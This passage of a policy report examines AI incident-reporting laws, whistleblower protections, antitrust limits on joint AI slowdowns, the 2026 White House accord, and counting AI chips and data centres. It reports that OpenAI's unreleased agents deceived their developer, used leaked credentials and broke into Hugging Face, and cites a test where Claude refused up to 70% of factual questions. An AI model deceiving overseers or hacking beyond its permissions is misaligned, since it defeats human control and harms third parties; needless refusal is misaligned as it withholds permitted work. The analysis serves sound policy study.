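| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". The code specifies 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |
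| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Whistleblowers** | Safety staff can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers | The Act has no protection of its own, but state labour law covers reports to supervisors and public bodies | EU law protects workers who report breaches to the authorities and, in limited circumstances, to the public |

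California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer initially judges whether an event qualifies. The public cannot demand to see the reports, though the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A company that expected to lose a big customer by filing a report would save money by paying the fine instead. The European penalty is a much stronger deterrent, but the Commission could not impose it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

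The European rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report begins once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not limited to internal use, so the duty might cover its smaller part in the attack. California's law applies to unreleased models and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. That makes the law a better precedent than the European rules for pacing, where unreleased models matter most.

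Congress has not overridden the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but nobody has formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). A US Justice Department task force targets California's AI laws, among others, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). California is meanwhile considering stricter rules, and in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to expand incident reporting.

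### Would a duty to report have prevented the attack?

The three deadlines would have had very different effects, depending on when OpenAI concluded that it had something to report.

| Start of the clock | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU code) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, around when a team saw agents online | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, the network alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
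| 5 July, discovery of the compromised service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the reporting deadlines had run from 5 July, a regulator in New York or Brussels would have heard before the break-in, but California's might not have heard until nine days after it. California's 15-day limit is far too long when agents can break into another company in less than a week.

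But OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report any of the early events. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. A regulator could argue that the agents were deceiving their developer, but it would also have to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The European code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches fits best, but it is hard to apply because the model was unreleased. These laws mostly define an incident by the harm it does, and the events seen in May and June were near misses.

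If a law had covered near misses and OpenAI had reported the one in late May, a regulator could have told Hugging Face that the agents were already using its leaked credentials. Hugging Face might then have searched for other leaked credentials and cancelled them. This assumes that an emergency office or a financial regulator would have understood a novel AI incident within a few weeks, which is optimistic.

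The reporting duty might have done more good inside OpenAI. Someone senior would have had to decide on 27 June or 5 July whether the event was reportable, and to do that they would have needed to know what the agents were writing to one another. OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. A reporting law would give other companies a reason to do the same before they have a similar attack.

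Agreements between governments depend on the same reports. The United States can use its incident hotline with China only for incidents that American officials know about.

### Employees who speak up

The largest warning from inside the industry, the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, was deliberately general. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They say the world still lacks the technology and institutions to deliberately slow automated AI development, and they ask the US government to support international work on both.

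The signatories ask only for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Signing the statement was fairly safe, because some of the signatories' own bosses signed too and it contains no company secrets. It is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but without inside information it gives a regulator nothing to investigate. An inspector needs to know which model and test were involved and which warning somebody ignored. An employee who passes on these details takes a much bigger risk.

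In early October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it for OpenAI. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. After the three published their side, OpenAI repeated that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It has not said publicly what they shared or with whom.

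The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans, says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case is different. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

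The three addressed this letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time" and that they stayed within their jobs when dealing with outsiders. They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They ask the company to keep its promises to outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

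Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential material, and the researchers have an interest in presenting themselves well. But reporting suffers either way. If OpenAI's policies were as clear as it says, it could publish the part that covers evaluators. Until it does, a cautious employee will probably tell METR or Apollo as little as possible, and evaluators will lose conversations that help them find their blind spots.

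SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak even if his account is fully correct. It protects safety staff who tell the government, or responsible people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of the Act. METR is a private organisation, so the Act does not cover reports to it. California could fix this by adding approved embedded evaluators as protected recipients. Companies would object that staff could then share trade secrets without penalty, but these evaluators already handle confidential material, and the protection could be limited to information about safety.

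### Why pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not if it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers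 and others now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Aircraft operators must immediately report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The NTSB can compel evidence and publishes its findings, but people suing for damages can't use its conclusions in court. Airlines and manufacturers help with the investigation but don't control its conclusions.

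AI has almost none of this. The authorities that receive incident reports are often part of the same government that may prosecute, and a company gets no general immunity for reporting its own incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, 15 states told it to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and in November California sued. These are reasonable responses to a serious attack, but another company's lawyers could easily conclude from them that it is safer to say nothing, which is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

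Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so a report without a name rarely identifies its author. But perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular failure in an unreleased model, and only a few companies could have built it. An account of how a model misbehaved may also reveal how its developer trained it, whereas a pilot's report doesn't reveal an airline's trade secrets. Pilots also risk their own lives if a hazard goes unreported, which gives them a motive to report that AI researchers mostly lack.

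Governments could still copy part of the bargain. A neutral body could collect near misses from all frontier developers, remove technical details that would help a competitor, and warn the other developers within days. A company that reported promptly could face a lower penalty. Deciding what counts as an honest mistake would be the difficult part. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that an internal service had been compromised, and a regulator would have to judge whether a decision like that deserved leniency.

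## Reaching agreements between competing companies

If AI companies set up a neutral body to collect reports of near misses, their staff would regularly tell competitors about failures in unreleased models. Competition law limits what rivals may discuss and agree to, and it becomes a much bigger obstacle if the companies want to slow down together. Customers usually benefit when rivals race to improve their products, so a joint promise to improve them more slowly looks a lot like a cartel's promise to produce less.

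### How US law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company that acts alone. A developer can spend three extra months testing a model, and its rivals can do the same because they think it's sensible, without anyone breaking the law. But if they promise one another to do the extra testing, that agreement could violate Section 1.

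Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves ("per se" illegal) because they almost always hurt customers. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output are the standard examples. The plaintiff has to prove that the companies made the agreement, but the court won't consider their reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then try to show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

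A joint limit on AI development could fall under either test. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to keep it from pushing down prices, and the Supreme Court held that this was illegal in itself. An agreement to hold back better AI models would also keep products off the market. The oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

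Good intentions may not help much either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and should take such arguments to Congress. AI companies that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would make almost the same argument, and it could fail even under the more lenient test.

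The US government has also challenged an alleged agreement about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled. Unlike the carmakers' alleged delay, a slowdown by AI companies would be meant to protect the public, but a court might leave it to Congress to decide whether that difference matters.

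The penalties are large enough to worry executives. Individuals who take part in a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a court found that a slowdown had made the service worth 5% less for a year, their loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. California's maximum fine for not reporting an incident is $1 million, so a cautious lawyer would worry more about cooperating too closely on safety than about reporting late.

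### Four agreements and their legal risks

Sharing incident reports carries the least antitrust risk, because it leaves every company free to build and sell what it likes. A court would almost certainly judge it by its effects on competition. A report about a misbehaving model could also reveal when the model will come out or how its developer trained it, and rivals could use this to coordinate their plans. Companies can reduce this danger by reporting only past events, leaving out prices and release dates, and sending the reports through a neutral body that removes commercial details. They should also let smaller developers join. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This is a helpful precedent because some AI incidents are cyberattacks.

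Shared tests are a little riskier. They can help competition by letting customers compare the safety of different products, but established companies can use a standard to keep competitors out. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had filled a standards meeting with their supporters to vote down a rival plastic product, and a jury found against one of them. AI companies would face less legal risk if they published the tests, gave outsiders a real say in the design and kept the tests affordable for small developers. Each company should also decide for itself what to do about a bad result, because if they all agreed not to sell a model that failed, they would be jointly restricting supply.

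A minimum testing period before release would restrict supply directly, since customers would have to wait for a finished product, but the harm might be modest. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a 30-day wait would leave customers with models about 1.2 points less capable, and a 90-day wait about 3.5 points. These gaps would not grow over time if the wait did not slow research. A period no longer than the tests require would be easier to defend, especially if a company that finished sooner could release sooner. Having the government set the period would be safer still. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft executive order in May 2026 proposed a 90-day government review of powerful models before release, and that the order President Trump signed cut this to 30 days after industry objections.

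A cap on the rate of capability growth is the riskiest of the four. If companies agreed to halve the rate from 14 points a year to 7, customers would be 7 points further behind than they would otherwise have been after one year and 14 after two, so the harm would keep growing. The companies could argue that capability is a matter of quality, and that courts should not condemn such an unfamiliar agreement without studying its effects. Even if courts accepted this, the companies might still lose, because the main benefit of a cap is safety, which the engineers' case makes difficult to use as a defence.

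Narrowing the cap would help somewhat. It could apply only to the use of AI in AI research, only when outside evaluators can no longer keep up, and only for a fixed number of months. Companies could continue to compete on price, reliability and new uses for existing models. Even so, few lawyers would advise a company to sign without government protection.

An American exemption would not protect companies that sell worldwide from competition law in other countries. The European Union's competition rules explicitly prohibit agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology.

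### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Altman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

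Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of controls and audits:

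1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
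4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and other large companies have long managed risk in a similar way, with one team running the controls, others checking them, and the board overseeing both. This structure is sensible and might have helped OpenAI in July, when people who saw the warning signs didn't get them to anyone who understood them. But an auditor who asks whether controls are working as intended takes the company's intentions as given. A company could therefore pass easily with undemanding controls, and might fail if it attempted more ambitious ones.

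Much of the accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would suffer some embarrassment but no fine. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the public or to its rivals. The layers also don't limit how fast capabilities may grow.

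The signatories disagree about what they have achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description is closer to the text, because the accord could support a pacing agreement later but does little to pace AI development now.

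The accord is modest, which reduces its legal risk. Each company promises to control its own models, which it could do without consulting anyone. The main joint commitment is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. This resembles the agreement on common tests and would require the same precautions. The president's signature would not protect the companies if they discussed release dates or the speed of research at these meetings.

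### The lawsuit and the argument over an exemption

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named in the suit as SpaceXAI) in a federal court in Northern California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages, a court order to stop the alleged conduct and a jury trial. All four companies signed the accord 11 days after the suit was filed.

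The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's September essay as the proposal and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis as the acceptance. It cites as confirmation a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said a few days later that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

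According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They want to represent subscribers across the country.

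The suit is at an early stage, and the first important question for the court will probably be whether the complaint describes an agreement at all. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies because similar behaviour by rivals does not by itself suggest that they conspired. The AI companies can argue that their leaders endorsed an idea but never agreed on a speed, a date or a way to enforce either. Lehane's statement is more awkward for them because it describes joint work, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

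The plaintiffs would also need to show that they lost something. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in November. OpenAI had delayed a model in September, but a company may delay its own product for safety reasons. If the four companies did agree to slow down, subscribers have so far seen little effect. The case would be much stronger if the companies adopted a numerical cap.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Amodei wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and the complaint cites this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, other companies will have a reason not to ask whether their safety plans are lawful, even though regulators should want them to ask.

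The companies disagree about how much they need an exemption. Amodei requested one for conversations, and such an exemption would help with shared tests and incident reports but might not cover a binding cap. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, though he welcomed consistent federal safety rules. The best argument for an exemption is that no company can slow down much alone without badly hurting its business, and that the public would gain from a joint decision to slow down even if subscribers lost a little. Existing law gives courts almost no way to count that wider benefit.

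Officials in Washington have been unsympathetic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has also expressed doubts. The administration has accused the companies of "moat-digging", or seeking safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

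This accusation is more convincing for some agreements than for others. An agreement that required expensive tests could easily shut out a small company. When the White House met leading developers in August to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models, smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A cap that applied only to the leaders would instead let followers catch up. If the same cap applied to everyone, it would preserve the existing order and benefit the company in front most. An exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only the leading developers, required a government official to attend and expired after a year or two.

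### Ways to coordinate without a new exemption

Companies can avoid the problem most simply by acting separately. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed their own agreements with outside evaluators, and neither needed the other's permission. But if companies used the same evaluator, such as METR, and it told one about another's release plans, a court might infer that they were coordinating through it. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing its findings to everyone at once and keeping each company's confidential material separate.

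A company could also announce what it would do if its rivals slowed down. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did. Such a statement requires no negotiation, but it carries legal risk because the FTC can treat a public invitation to collude as an offence even if nobody accepts. A promise to a regulator, or a published safety policy with technical thresholds, would be less risky than a message aimed at competitors.

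Companies are free to lobby together for a law, even one they hope will restrict competition. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since the 1960s. If Congress then required a testing period or capped the speed of AI research, the companies would only have to obey the law and would not need an agreement with one another. Legislation is the best way to impose a cap because it also binds developers who never wanted one, but it depends on Congress, which could take years to act.

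For more modest plans, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan, and the department says whether it currently expects to challenge it. A favourable letter on incident reports or common tests would reassure company lawyers, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private plaintiffs. It requires courts to judge joint research by its effects. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Organisations that develop standards can get similar protection. Companies could use the Act to build safety tests together, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the joint project, so it would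 not protect a cap.

The government already has one tool that could protect a cap. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that rivals could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general has to consult the chair of the FTC, and must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. An administration that wants AI companies to go faster presumably won't use this power, but one that believed AI was a threat to national security could at least try it without waiting for Congress.

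### How well companies have kept earlier promises

AI companies had made voluntary safety promises before the 2026 accord. Seven made them at the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Companies may do more on security than they disclose, so the scores partly measure openness, but a rival could not rely on security measures it had no evidence of.

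Companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and four more followed. Each promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By METR's count in 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks.

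| Record in 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| **Published a framework** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| **Published a draft by the deadline and a full version in August** | xAI |
| **No framework in METR's count** | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

All the American companies at the frontier published something, which is better than many sceptics expected. Some of the companies that published nothing were not building the most capable models, so their absence matters less. But the companies that published nothing also include Chinese and European developers of open-weight models, and an agreement would eventually need to cover these developers.

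Publishing a framework is easy, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. The other Seoul promises are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation for the model until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing, while Google said it was meeting its commitments. Both sides could make a case because the promise did not specify how soon a company must publish.

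Companies have also weakened their frameworks under competitive pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. Neither company hid the change, and both had a point about the limits of acting alone. Still, a promise gives rivals little reason to slow down if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

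The companies have had more success with exchanging information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum has published technical guidance on testing and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is close to the incident-sharing agreement that carries the least legal risk. Outsiders can't easily tell how well it works, because members share the information privately. The information also goes only to members, so a warning about OpenAI's agents would not automatically have reached Hugging Face.

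In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. They relaxed some of the models' external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

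Each company therefore published some unflattering facts about itself as well as its rival, and neither had to agree to delay or withhold a product. The tests covered only models already available to customers, and each company chose its own tests. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Either company could have ended the tests in the same way to avoid embarrassment. For cross-tests to be useful for pacing, the companies would have to commit to them in advance, repeat them on a fixed schedule and include unreleased models. A neutral evaluator could run a rival's tests on those models, so that the rival learned whether a model had passed but not how capable it was.

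## Counting AI chips and data centres from outside

Embedded evaluators and cross-tests work only where a company lets outsiders in. A government that suspects another of secretly racing to build advanced AI can't expect that access, but it can look for the chips. Chips are harder to hide than algorithms, which fit on a portable drive, or researchers, who can work almost anywhere. Enough chips to train a frontier model require large buildings, a lot of electricity and cooling.

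Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Those factories depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Advanced logic, memory and packaging also limit production, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks all three. Ownership is concentrated too, with five American companies holding about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

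Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and a small AI cluster looks much like any other server room. The rapid growth in chip sales also favours their approach. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years' chips about 84%. A registry that recorded only new chips as they left the factory would therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power within a year, though it would leave out millions of older chips.

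Outsiders have six main ways to count.

| Method | What it reveals | Main weakness | Does it need the other side's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips each maker has sold | Buyers can resell chips, and some makers publish little | Not for published accounts, but yes for factory inspections |
| Customs data | Which countries the chips enter | False declarations and broad product categories | No, while governments keep publishing the data |
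| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a particular chip is | Someone may copy the chip's secret key | Usually, and always for chips the other side makes |
| Satellite and thermal images | The size of a site and whether it is running | Small or disguised sites | Not for satellites, but yes for drones |
| Electricity use | The most chips a site could run | Other equipment uses power too | Usually, because the site or its supplier holds the records |
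| Intelligence gathering | Plans, purposes and hidden sites | Nobody can put a figure on the error | No |

### Sales records and customs data

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price to estimate how many were sold. If Nvidia earned $30 billion from a chip that sold for $30,000, it sold a million of them. If the real price was $25,000, it sold 1.2 million, so an error in the estimated price makes the count wrong too. Epoch can check its totals against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

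Nvidia's accounts leave out the chips that China makes for itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a reported plan for a data centre whose chips would not appear in any American sales record. Such chips are a small part of world supply for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Customs data show where chips go after they are sold. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so a mismatch between their records can point to smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record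 goods in transit differently.

Customs categories are also too broad to single out AI chips, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has to use a code for processors and controllers in general as a stand-in. Smugglers can also lie about what they are shipping. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, that the shipper had labelled as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

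Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence but covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found for Malaysia alone.

### Checking where a chip is

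A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the connection is poor. The method can confirm that a chip is still in a country such as Malaysia, but it can't locate a chip that doesn't reply.

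The weak point is the chip's private key, a secret number that it uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can have another machine in the right country answer instead. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a capable state with physical access to them. In 2024 they thought better-protected chips were at least two years away. They also described a small trusted processor that inspectors could add to existing chips inside a tamper-proof case. It would take one to two years to develop and about another year to make and fit. Both designs are hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning features built into or around a chip that report or restrict how it is used.

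Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. It may help an honest data centre find missing stock, but a smuggler won't install it. China is also wary of location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. Beijing would be unlikely to accept location checks unless its own engineers could examine the design.

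### What satellites can see

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public account of how to size a data centre from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database starts with news reports, permits and free low-resolution satellite images, which show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts then buy sharper images and look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse rarely has all three. At 30 centimetres per pixel or better, they can count the fans on each cooling unit and estimate how much heat it removes. They then calculate

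power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit implied almost exactly the same. The method can also go badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Epoch now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 400 megawatts usually means somewhere between about 290 and 560.

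Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power without the other side's help. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings elsewhere on the campus. Water vapour and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that some of these were running. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips the three operating buildings probably held. They estimated that these chips had as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because they had to guess the type of chip as well as the power.

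Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. Epoch sometimes gets them from drones, but drone flights in another country would need its government's permission. Satellites can measure heat too, but generally in less detail.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rival could also use images to spot a new site many months before it trains anything.

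Epoch estimates that its database of data centres covered only 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are American, and online permits and company announcements make American sites easier to study. China can therefore learn more about American data centres from public sources than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. Governments with their own spy satellites presumably do better than Epoch, but they don't publish their error rates.

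### Electricity and intelligence

Electricity use limits how many chips a site can run, and is most useful for checking a declaration. If a country reports 20,000 H100s at a site, the chips should need about 28 megawatts, and inspectors would want an explanation if the site drew 100.

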